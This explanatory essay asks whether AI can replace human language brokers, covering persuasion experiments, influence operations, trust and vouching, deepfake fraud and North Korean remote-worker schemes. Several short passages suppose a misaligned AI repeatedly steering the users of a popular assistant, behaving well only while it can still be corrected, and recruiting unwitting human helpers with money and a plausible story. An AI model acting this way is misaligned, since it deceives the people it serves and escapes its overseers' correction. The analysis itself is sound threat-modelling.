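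Much of the advantage may disappear in speech. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word message takes about two minutes to say, and few farmers would let a stranger on the phone talk that long. The comparison was also between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the result may not apply to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, which is what many brokers were.

Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about an issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. The solar company needs farmers to sign leases, so a model that only convinces them that solar power is a good idea may not help much.

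Models can still persuade people to act when the approach suits the action. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. But £1 is a very small sum, and the result may not apply to a decision like signing away a field for 25 years.

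### Comparing languages and countries

Almost all of this evidence is in English. The two large British projects, Lin and colleagues' experiments, and a smaller American study described below included about 90,800 people who talked to a model or a human persuader. Only about 2% were in the Polish experiment, and nearly all the rest used English. Poland is also a wealthy European country, and there is a great deal of Polish text online, so success there is weak evidence that models can persuade people in Hausa or Khmer.

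*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people in India, Britain and the United States. It measures whether conversations about public policy, finance and health strengthened or reversed people's beliefs and affected what they did, including with money. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 12. Statistically significant differences may still be small, and these tests compare countries rather than languages, but the pattern is a good reason not to assume that a British result will hold in India.

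*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) compared persuasion in Japanese and English, using a language model to simulate the listeners. The simulated Japanese listeners were easier to persuade, but this may only reflect how the model portrays Japanese people.

There seem to be no persuasion experiments with real listeners in low-resource languages. The closest evidence is probably Maurya's survey in rural India, where women answered many more questions when the voice used local dialect and respectful forms of address. However, getting someone to answer a question is much easier than changing her mind about contraception.

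Models may be less persuasive in small languages. A model that slips into Swahili while arguing in Maasai will not sound convincing. Its training data will also contain fewer facts about the region, and the British experiments suggest that facts matter most for persuasion.

### Does it matter that the speaker is foreign?

Outsiders often wanted a local broker because people distrusted foreigners. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether this distrust weakens an AI's arguments. The researchers told 403 American adults that a new chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

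People told that the chatbot was Chinese trusted its intentions less before the conversation than people told it was American. They still changed their minds about as much and did not argue back more. The analysis excluded anyone who forgot the chatbot's supposed origin, so inattention does not explain the result. On average, opinions moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side. There was no control group, so some of that change might have happened anyway, but this does not affect the comparison between the two labels.

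The finding is encouraging for an openly foreign company or state that wants to persuade people. It may not extend to issues in which the foreign country has an obvious interest, since neither topic had much to do with China. A "Chinese" chatbot that argued for abandoning Taiwan might have met more resistance. The chatbot also wrote perfect English, so the experiment does not show how people react to a foreigner who gets local manners wrong.

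### Facts, tailoring and cultural fit

A broker's persuasiveness could come from knowing the facts, knowing the listener or knowing how local people expect to be addressed. The experiments mostly support the first explanation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, instructing models to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

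Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary chatbots with versions that avoided facts and evidence. In Canada, conversations with the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points, while the version without facts raised it by 2.5. On the preference scale, removing facts reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

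Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. In the 2025 British experiments, giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average. In Poland, removing personal tailoring made no significant difference. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), also found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one, although interaction clearly helped in the later experiments with longer conversations.

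Some researchers disagree about whether tailoring a message to its audience makes it more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* argues that tailoring has worked in a variety of settings and that most scholars accept that it is effective. Both sides may be partly right, because the experiments gave models fairly little information about each person, such as age, party and stated opinion. A broker might know that a farmer's daughter needs money for university, which could matter more than any number of demographic details.

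None of these experiments tested *cultural fit*. Even without personal tailoring, the Polish chatbot wrote in Polish about Polish issues, so every version probably fitted Polish culture fairly well. To isolate cultural fit, researchers would have to keep the argument the same and vary only the manner. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) uses this kind of design for workplace emails. Japanese readers compared three translations of each email, made with different amounts of guidance about Japanese manners, and rated how appropriate each one was and whether they would comply with the request. A similar experiment with political arguments would show whether a blunt model with good facts can persuade people who expect more courtesy.

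The importance of facts also suggests that models will be less persuasive when the relevant facts are local. A model can give a farmer 30 facts about solar panels but may have no information about the neighbour who leased out a field and never got paid. If that is why the farmer objects, facts about panels will not address the objection.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Models that made more factual claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, an automatic checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and 78% when they gave it other instructions.

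The study also estimated that a model built with all the most persuasive options would move opinions by about 16 points and make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one for the average model in the study.

The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Lin and colleagues also found that accuracy did not predict persuasion. In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

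Listeners in the 2026 experiments did not reliably notice false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the other side had lied or made things up. One of the researchers also warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

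This matters most to outsiders who need a lasting relationship. If the company's model overstates the panels' yield, the farmers will find out within a year and tell everyone. A criminal group plans to be gone by then. How much this matters to a foreign state depends on whether the state wants an ally or just a particular election result.

### Foreign influence operations

Foreign states have used models to write in other languages for several years, and AI companies have reported on the operations they caught. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The Russian operation Doppelganger generated comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, and the Chinese operation Spamouflage generated text in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Models largely removed the language barrier for these operations, but few real people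 paid attention to them. OpenAI rated none of the five above 2 on a scale of reach from 1 to 6, which means they posted on several platforms without spreading into real communities.

Other reports from that period describe similar results. OpenAI found that most of an Iranian operation's English and Spanish social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for clients with interests in different countries. The accounts wrote in the languages of the people they pretended to be and interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. US intelligence agencies concluded in September 2024 that AI had improved and sped up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

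One exception did find an audience. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used its models to write Spanish articles critical of the United States, and that news sites in Latin America had published them, in some cases apparently as paid content. The operation could produce the articles without a local writer, but it relied on local publishers to reach readers. Those publishers may not have known who had written the articles or why. This fits the fourth premise of the replacement argument, that an outsider can get what the machine lacks from people who do not share the outsider's aims.

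These reports mostly count posts, followers and reactions, so they are weak evidence of how many minds an operation changed. They also leave out operations that nobody caught, and a company cannot see what people do with an open model on their own computers. The numbers may be low partly because the operations were detected early.

The operations may also have changed since 2024, when they mostly posted messages for anyone to read. The experiments suggest that conversation is more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, citing Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 among other sources. The low reach of posts in 2024 is therefore only a rough guide to what conversational operations can achieve now.

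Wide reach does not guarantee influence. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human writers and reached a large audience. Gregory Eady and colleagues later found no meaningful relationship between American Twitter users' exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in their attitudes or voting. A small group of users accounted for most of the exposure, and many of them were strong Republicans whom the posts had little room to persuade.

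### An audience that can leave

The main objection to the experiments is that researchers paid people to take part, while real audiences can ignore a stranger. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* describes research by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who concluded that political chatbots have much less influence in practice than they could because it is hard to get many people to talk to them. Experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain add that Lin and colleagues' participants were volunteers and that the study did not measure how they voted.

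Suppose a foreign state sends messages to a million voters, 1% of them stay for a full conversation, and each of those people moves 10 points (all invented figures). The average opinion among the million moves by only 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, the average shift after a month is 0.04 points. The same 10,000 conversations would be much more useful to a criminal group, which needs to deceive only a few people.

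The experiments offer a small counterargument. Participants in the 2025 British study could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, while somebody reading messages on a bus has other distractions.

A stronger reply is that people now start conversations with AI themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. Others bring a chatbot into an argument on social media. Models can also persuade people without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examines the persuasive techniques they use in everyday conversations.

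But only whoever controls the chatbot has direct access to this audience. A foreign ministry that rents access to a model still has to find its own listeners, as it would with a human advocate. A state with influence over a popular chatbot company is much better placed, and the experiment with the Chinese label suggests that users would not necessarily discount the chatbot's claims. A company can put a sales assistant on its own website, where visitors have already shown some interest.

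A misaligned AI that already served as a popular assistant would have the largest advantage, because people would already be bringing it questions in their own languages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the effect of the models' arguments fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but most assistants talk to their users far more often than that, so a misaligned one could return to a subject many times. It is still unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get tired of hearing the same opinion. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns with measurements after each session, should help researchers find out.

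## Trust networks, vouching and face-to-face credibility

A model's explanation may convince a farmer that solar panels pay better than goats. But before signing a 25-year lease, the farmer also has to believe that this company will still be paying rent in year 20. More facts about panels won't settle that, and neither will perfect grammar, because a swindler can also promise rent fluently.

Fluency used to be better evidence of local ties than it is now. A stranger who spoke the local dialect well had probably lived in the district for years, and had a landlord, creditors and perhaps in-laws who could help an angry farmer find him. Software lets people talk like locals without any of these ties. As farmers learn this, they will probably give less weight to a good accent.

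### The Maghribi traders

Merchants had a similar problem in the eleventh century. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean, and many of their letters survive from the *geniza* (a storeroom for old writings) of a synagogue in Cairo. A merchant in Egypt who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them. The agent could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to check.

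The economist Avner Greif used the letters to explain why merchants hired such agents anyway. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) argues that the traders formed a coalition. Members employed one another as agents, sent each other news of who had cheated, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member. An agent who robbed one merchant could therefore lose his income from all of them.

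Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, uses a simple game-theoretical model to explain why a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott, even if the cheat was good at selling. Agents stay honest to protect the income they expect from future work. A known cheat expects little because nobody else will hire him, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. Merchants therefore save money by avoiding the cheat, and the boycott does not depend on loyalty. It can still break down if finding a new agent costs more than this saving, or if merchants never hear about the cheating.

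Sometimes the news spread widely. Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's later book, describes Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily. Sumhun had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors there, but the associate didn't. The creditors wrote angry letters to people all along the Mediterranean, and Sumhun complained that the letters had "reached everyone".

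Edwards and Ogilvie dispute Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders relied on courts as well as reputation, much as European merchants did. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that he had always noted their use of courts for various purposes. By his count, the documents reflect thousands of agency relationships but include fewer than six court papers that might concern a dispute with an agent. That is strikingly few, although a credible threat of legal action can also keep disputes out of court. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a closed group punished cheats together.

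### What the grain dealer could lose

Suppose the grain dealer in the invented district, who has lent money to half the farmers, tells them that the solar company will pay its rent. He earns $15,000 a year from customers who trust him and expects to trade for ten more years, so his good name is worth about $150,000 to him, ignoring interest. The company could gain $40,000 by taking the land and not paying the first year's rent, so it would never bribe him with more than that to lie. If all his customers would leave him over the lie, he should refuse. The farmers don't have to trust the company, or even think the dealer is a good man, as long as they know roughly what he would lose.

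In general, a voucher's word is credible when

*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that people find out and punish him, *L* is what he then loses, and *B* is the largest bribe that the stranger would pay. Here the dealer is credible as long as *p* is above 40,000/150,000, or about 27%.

If only the farmers whom the company cheated stopped dealing with him, and they were a tenth of his customers, he would lose $15,000 and would gain by taking the bribe. In a coalition like Greif's, the other customers would stop dealing with him too. A dealer who plans to retire in a year also has only $15,000 to lose. And if the company stood to gain $200,000, it could offer him more than his reputation is worth, so he might be a reliable voucher for a small deal such as a lease but not for a large one such as a dam.

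He could also be honest but mistaken. If he thinks the company has a 5% chance of defaulting, and all his customers would blame him, vouching has an expected cost of $7,500 (0.05 × $150,000). He should ask for at least that much as a fee, or investigate the company until he is more confident. If investigating reduces the risk to 1%, the expected cost falls to $1,500. The farmers benefit from his investigation, which most of them could not do themselves.

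Malintzin's assurance to Moctezuma was weak by this test, because she had no customers in Tenochtitlan to lose if the Spaniards mistreated him. The threat of death probably persuaded him more than her word did.

### Bridging two groups and belonging to one

The sociologist Ronald Burt studied a different part of a broker's value, the advantage of knowing people in two groups that have little contact with each other. He calls the gap between such groups a *structural hole*. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004) starts from the observation that people's opinions and behaviour are more alike within groups than between them, so someone who knows people on both sides hears more kinds of news, often earlier, and can spot a deal neither side would have thought of. But Burt's later review, *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), attributes trust and reputation to closed networks, in which people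 have many ways of hearing about each other's bad behaviour.

A language broker is valuable when few others can communicate with both sides, but that scarcity also makes the broker's claims hard to check. Tisquantum could invent threats because few other people carried news between the English and the Wampanoag.

A model trained on text from both groups already has much of the information advantage that Burt describes, but it belongs to neither group. The farmers can stop selling grain to a dealer who misled them, and their sisters can refuse to marry his sons, but they have no comparable way to punish a model.

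### Deposits, escrow, records and names

An outsider with no one to vouch for them can stake money instead. The solar company could deposit three years' rent in a local bank, with instructions to pay the farmers if the company misses a payment. This is credible for the same reason as the dealer's word, provided that the deposit is larger than the gain from cheating. Someone still has to decide whether the company broke its promise, which is easy for missed rent but hard for a promise to hire local people "where possible". Money is also a poor stake when it can't repair the harm, as when a villager risks his life by naming a militia's informant.

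*Escrow* means that a third party holds a payment until the other side delivers. It suits a single sale between strangers, since neither needs a reputation. But both have to trust whoever holds the money, and swindlers have set up fake escrow websites. Escrow also requires the deal to have an end point, which an alliance doesn't have. An AI without a bank account could use a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that releases cryptocurrency when certain conditions are met. The program can confirm that a payment arrived, but someone has to report whether the lorry contained the promised grain.

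A long record of good conduct is harder to fake quickly, but a seller with 500 honest sales of $20 has shown only that it won't cheat for $20. A swindler waiting for a $50,000 order would have behaved the same way. A misaligned AI might likewise behave well for as long as people could still correct it, so its record would be weak evidence about what it would do afterwards. People can also buy the use of someone else's record. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that North Koreans who apply for Western jobs under false identities pay to use other people's social media and professional networking accounts, often with years of genuine activity.

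The last substitute is the name of a known institution. A bank that cheats farmers in one district may lose customers in the next, so its name works somewhat like membership of Greif's coalition. An AI company's name does the same for its assistant. This fails if the cheated farmers have no way to let other customers know. It also fails if the institution is a front. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026), Erick Prince of New York used his company, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers to American businesses. He knew that the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities, but the businesses thought that somebody with a reputation to protect had checked them.

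An openly foreign company can use all four substitutes, but a criminal group has more trouble because a deposit leaves a trail and the group wants to keep its name secret.

### Asking in person

People are also more likely to agree to a request made face to face, even when the person asking has staked nothing. Western News (2017) describes an experiment by Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns in which 45 people made requests of 450 strangers. Asking in person was 34 times as effective as asking by email, so six requests in person would get about as many agreements as 200 emails.

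This ratio is so large partly because people rarely agree to a request emailed by a stranger. If 2% agree by email, 68% would have to agree in person to give the same ratio. For an outsider with a speech model, it is more useful to compare asking in person with asking by phone or video call. Roghanizad and Bohns did this in *Should I Ask Over Zoom, Phone, Email, or In-Person?* (2021), with 490 people asking for help and 1,490 responding, according to Carrier Management (2021). Asking in person still worked best. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), Cornell University's account of the research, recommends a call over an email or text when a meeting is impossible. beSpacific's *Should I email, text, or call?* quotes Bohns as saying that in one study requests in person were 67% more effective than calls.

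If 60% of people agree in person, about 36% would agree on a call. This is a minor handicap for an outsider who wants many small favours. Someone who visits 20 people in a day would get 12 agreements, while a model that phones 1,000 would get about 360. The handicap matters more to the solar company when it needs one particular official to say yes.

These experiments measured small favours, and people may agree in person because refusing someone to their face is awkward, rather than because they trust them. A farmer who seems to agree with a visitor at the kitchen table may still refuse to sign the lease a week later.

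### When people learn that the caller is an AI

In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company received sales calls from either people or a chatbot. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold about as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told this thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less caring, even though the sales pitch was the same.

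People are much more used to AI now, so the effect may have shrunk. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, people still changed their opinions when they knew they were talking to an AI. But the customers in Luo's study had to decide whether to take out a loan, which depends more on trusting the other side than agreeing with an argument does.

Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt more "heard" by AI-written messages than by messages from other people, but felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI. An outsider who wants a friendly relationship therefore has a reason to hide their use of AI, but risks the other side finding out.

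There is less evidence about interpreters. A patient who learns that the interpreter is a machine might doubt the translation but not the doctor. In a small immigrant community, the patient may even prefer a machine, because a human interpreter might know her family.

### Cloned voices and stolen faces

People are bad at recognising artificial voices. Sarah Barrington and colleagues reported in 2025 that listeners thought a cloned voice and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Video can fool people too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

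A realistic face is most useful when it belongs to someone the target already trusts. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes a scheme in which hackers have stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. They take over a Telegram account, read the old conversations and send the account owner's contacts a link to a video call on a fake copy of Zoom or Teams. The contacts see the owner's face in a recording that the hackers secretly made while the owner was waiting for an earlier fake call to start.

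A recording cannot answer questions, so the hackers claim the sound is broken and type messages instead. They tell the contact to install a "fix", which gives them control of the computer. Meanwhile, they record the contact's face to use in the next call. The FBI says the hackers have begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business, but still overwhelmingly use real recordings.

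In effect, the friend vouches for the hackers without knowing it. Any damage to reputation falls on the friend, so the calculation that made the grain dealer credible does not apply. This suits thieves, who need only a few minutes of trust, but it would not help a state that wants an ally for ten years, because the real friend would eventually find out.

### North Korea's remote workers

Another North Korean scheme is the best modern test of how far an outsider can get with machine-generated English. Thousands of workers, many living in China or Russia, take remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities, and they have to pass as ordinary colleagues every day to keep those jobs. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85% to 90% of the revenue.

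Anthropic (2025), in its August threat report, described workers who relied on its model Claude to write professional emails and to explain workplace norms and cultural references. In the report's simulated examples, one user asks what "^_^" means, and another asks about a message that mentions the first picnic of the season. About 80% of the use looked like work for a current employer, and 10% was preparation for interviews.

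Anthropic's conclusion that AI removed the need for North Korea to train each worker for years may go too far. Anthropic inferred the workers' abilities from what they asked Claude, and workers with good English had less reason to ask about everyday things such as picnics. Anthropic also acknowledges that the scheme began before language models were in wide use, and Prince was helping the workers by June 2020. Models did not make the scheme possible, but they probably let North Korea use less skilled people and let each of them hold more jobs.

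These tools also did not remove the need for people in the United States. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) describes a soldier in Georgia and two men in California who let foreign workers use their names to apply for jobs. The men helped the workers get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and opened bank accounts for the wages. When an employer sent a laptop, the man whose name the worker was using installed software that let the worker control it from abroad. A house with several such laptops is known as a laptop farm.

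Christina Chapman ran a larger laptop farm in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme involved more than 300 companies and that she was sentenced to 102 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income* describes a man in Kyiv who sold stolen American identities, which the workers used to get jobs at 40 companies.

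Later evidence suggests that the workers now use more helpers, even though models have improved greatly since Anthropic's report. The FBI wrote in October 2026 that the workers were turning to paid helpers because employers and the police had got better at catching them. They now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings and provide urine samples. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes interviews in which an accomplice shows a face on video while the real worker pretends to have technical trouble and answers the questions by phone or chat. In July 2026 the FBI and other governments' agencies warned that the workers were also using AI to hide their identities. They still need a person to give fingerprints when an employer requires them.

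On the day of the October alert, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors allege, though no court has yet decided, that the two arrested Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies (Greig, 2026).

### Brokers and hired helpers

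Malintzin was a broker because she understood what Cortés and Moctezuma were negotiating about and changed what they said to each other. A man who hosts a laptop for a remote worker is a hired helper. He supplies an address and an internet connection, and does not need to know what the worker is programming.

Some of the Americans were closer to brokers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes Kejia Wang of New Jersey, who managed at least five other helpers and set up shell companies to receive the wages. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate who he knew was North Korean. So although this operation could hire strangers through job boards, one of its important members was connected to it through an old acquaintance.

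The court cases also show how little the North Koreans paid for help. Chapman's pay is from Fortune (2025), and the other figures are from the Justice Department.

| Helpers | Their pay | What the scheme earned | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $176,850 | over $17 million | about 1% |
| The soldier and two Californians | at least $59,347 | about $1.28 million | about 5% |
| Matthew Knoot, Nashville | $15,100 | over $250,000 | about 6% |
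| Prince | $89,000 | over $943,069 | about 9% |
| Kejia Wang and five others | nearly $700,000 | over $5 million | about 14% |

The shares are rough because some earnings figures are wages and others are total revenue, but they suggest that helpers have little bargaining power. One of the Californians received as little as $3,450. The group with the largest share included Wang, who did the most organising, though one case is not enough to show that the organising was the reason.

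A host has little leverage because almost anyone with a spare room can do the job. Cortés could not replace Malintzin, but the workers can advertise for another host. A host can unplug the laptop but can't reword the worker's emails. He also may not know who he is working for. The FBI says the workers often claim to be Chinese people who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. This supports the replacement argument's fourth premise, about unwitting help.

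However, the outsider now has to trust the helper. The wages may arrive in a bank account in the helper's name, and the worker in China cannot sue if the helper keeps them. A Maghribi merchant would have written to the helper's other employers. According to the FBI, the North Koreans threaten violence to demand payment, and Greig reports that they have hired people to go to laptop farmers' homes and intimidate them. They therefore need more helpers, who also have to be paid and might inform on them.

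Helpers also expose the outsider to the police. Suppose a group has 200 laptops and each farm has a 10% chance of being raided in a given year (invented figures). If all the laptops are in one farm, the group has a 10% chance of losing everything. Splitting them among 40 farms of five laptops each leaves the average loss at 20 laptops a year, but if the raids are independent, the group has practically no chance of losing them all. The FBI says that the workers have moved to more farms with fewer laptops. But with 40 farms, at least one raid becomes almost certain (1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%), and each raid gives investigators a helper to question and a set of messages to read.

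A need for helpers therefore limits an outsider less than a need for brokers did. It raises costs and the risk of arrests, but one helper can rarely block the operation or change its terms. How far this applies outside the American job market depends on how the other side decides whom to trust. Employers who hire remotely rely on documents, background checks and a face on a screen, all of which a helper can supply. The farmers in the invented district would want to know about the family ties of the company's representative. They would trust the grain dealer but not a hired stranger with a local address, and the dealer has $150,000 to lose.

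A misaligned AI could recruit helpers much as the North Koreans do, with a job advertisement and a plausible story. It would first need money and somewhere to keep it, and might need a helper to arrange this before it could pay one. It would also have no state behind it to make its threats believable, unless it hired people to do that. If many people already used it as an assistant, it could start with users who trusted it, but it would risk its provider's reputation, and one user who reported a strange request could alert the provider.

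## Where institutions use machines and where they keep human interpreters

Companies, hospitals and courts still pay for human interpreters, although software would cost them almost nothing. Whether they keep paying may not be a reliable sign of whether the software is good enough.

The institution that chooses between an interpreter and a machine often isn't the one harmed by translation mistakes. Suppose an interpreter costs $30 per appointment, while a machine is free but makes one extra serious mistake per 1,000 appointments, and each such mistake costs a patient $100,000 (all invented figures). The extra harm averages $100 per appointment, so the interpreter is worth the money. But if only one injured patient in ten sues and wins full compensation, the hospital expects to pay $10 per appointment and saves $20 by using the machine.

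Institutions can also keep interpreters after machines have become better at the job. The law may require it, a hospital may fear legal trouble if no interpreter is present, or nobody may have reviewed the contract for years. A criminal group has no such rules to follow, so a court's caution is weak evidence of what the group can do with machine translation.

### Fewer jobs than expected

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the Oxford economists Frey and Llanos-Paredes. In *Lost in translation* (2025), they report that translator employment suffered in parts of the United States where more people adopted Google Translate after its app came out in 2010. For the underlying study, they compared 695 local labour markets.

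A simple comparison of places could mislead. A city with many immigrants may use the app more and also hire more interpreters, which would hide any jobs lost to the app. A region in decline may lay off translators and turn to free software because money is short, which would exaggerate the app's effect on jobs.

The economists therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how much people use the app but is unlikely to affect translators in any other way. An invented example is a phone network that happened to reach some towns a year before others. If translator jobs then grew more slowly in the towns that got the network first, the app would be the most likely reason. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the app should make no difference, typically on an occupation that has nothing to do with languages. If the app seemed to reduce those jobs too,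 something else would be causing the losses.

Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The total still grew over that period, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts translators and interpreters together:

| Year | Jobs | Median pay | BLS forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | $43,300 | 83,000 by 2020 |
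| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 | 80,300 by 2026 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 | |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 | 75,400 by 2035 |

The newest row comes from BLS's *Interpreters and Translators* and the oldest from an archived BLS edition. The 2016 and 2023 figures come from separate articles on Slator, a news site for the language industry.

In 2010 the BLS expected the number of interpreter and translator jobs to grow 42% over the decade. At that pace there would have been about 92,000 jobs by 2023, or 14,000 more than there were. Frey's estimate of the loss is twice as large. It may be too high, but the BLS forecast may also have allowed for some automation, in which case the 14,000 figure is too low.

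The number of interpreter and translator jobs fell by 4,400, or nearly 6%, between 2023 and 2025. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* shows almost no change in the first year of that period, with 82,827 people in the occupation in 2023 and 82,682 in 2024.

The Oxford study compares local areas, so it misses some of the business that translators lose online. A translator in Ohio, for example, can lose a customer in New York to the app. The study also provides little evidence about language models, which became popular only near the end of the period it covers.

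Its other finding, which may matter more for brokers, is that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign language skills in other jobs. This held for all the languages studied, including Spanish, Chinese and German. A bilingual export manager translates, but also explains customers to the company and persuades them. A company that stops asking applicants for Spanish may lose that help without having decided to.

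### Pay for translators and for interpreters

Most of the evidence on translators alone is about freelancers, and it is bleak. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* uses Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment. Translation jobs on a large freelancing platform fell considerably for languages the new system covered, and the effect was larger for standardised jobs than for creative ones. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* cites data showing that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

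Those who still have work often do post-editing for much less money. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that one agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. A translator in Taiwan said that checking a machine's work properly is two or three times harder than translating. Many experienced translators refuse to do post-editing, and less skilled people take their place, which weakens the human check that institutions say they rely on.

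In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union whose members include literary translators, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 77% expected it to reduce their future income. Translators who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

There is much less evidence about interpreters alone. Hospitals, which mostly need interpreters, employed 6% of all interpreters and translators in 2023 and 7% in 2025, but rounding could explain the difference. BLS expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow because of video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter. It mentions AI mainly as a tool that makes translators and localisation specialists more efficient.

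Median pay for interpreters and translators together was 18% above the median for all US workers in 2025, down from 25% in 2016. The Financial Times writes that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true if the newspaper's average is a mean, which high earners pull above the median.

### Business meetings

Companies can automate interpreting in their meetings because no general law requires them to hire an interpreter. Microsoft Teams and Google Meet both offer speech translation during calls. A misunderstanding in a weekly meeting usually does little harm, because colleagues can ask again or send an email afterwards. The company also bears most of the consequences of its own mistakes, so its choices ought to be better evidence of translation quality than a hospital's.

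The available numbers are poor. Wordly's *As AI Concerns Grow, 66% of Organizations Now Say AI Translation Outperforms* (2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations rate AI translation and captions above human interpreters, but Wordly sells AI translation and commissioned the survey. The survey collected the opinions of 205 people who run meetings and events at large American and British companies. These planners see the invoice and hear any complaints, but they usually don't know the languages well enough to judge the translation.

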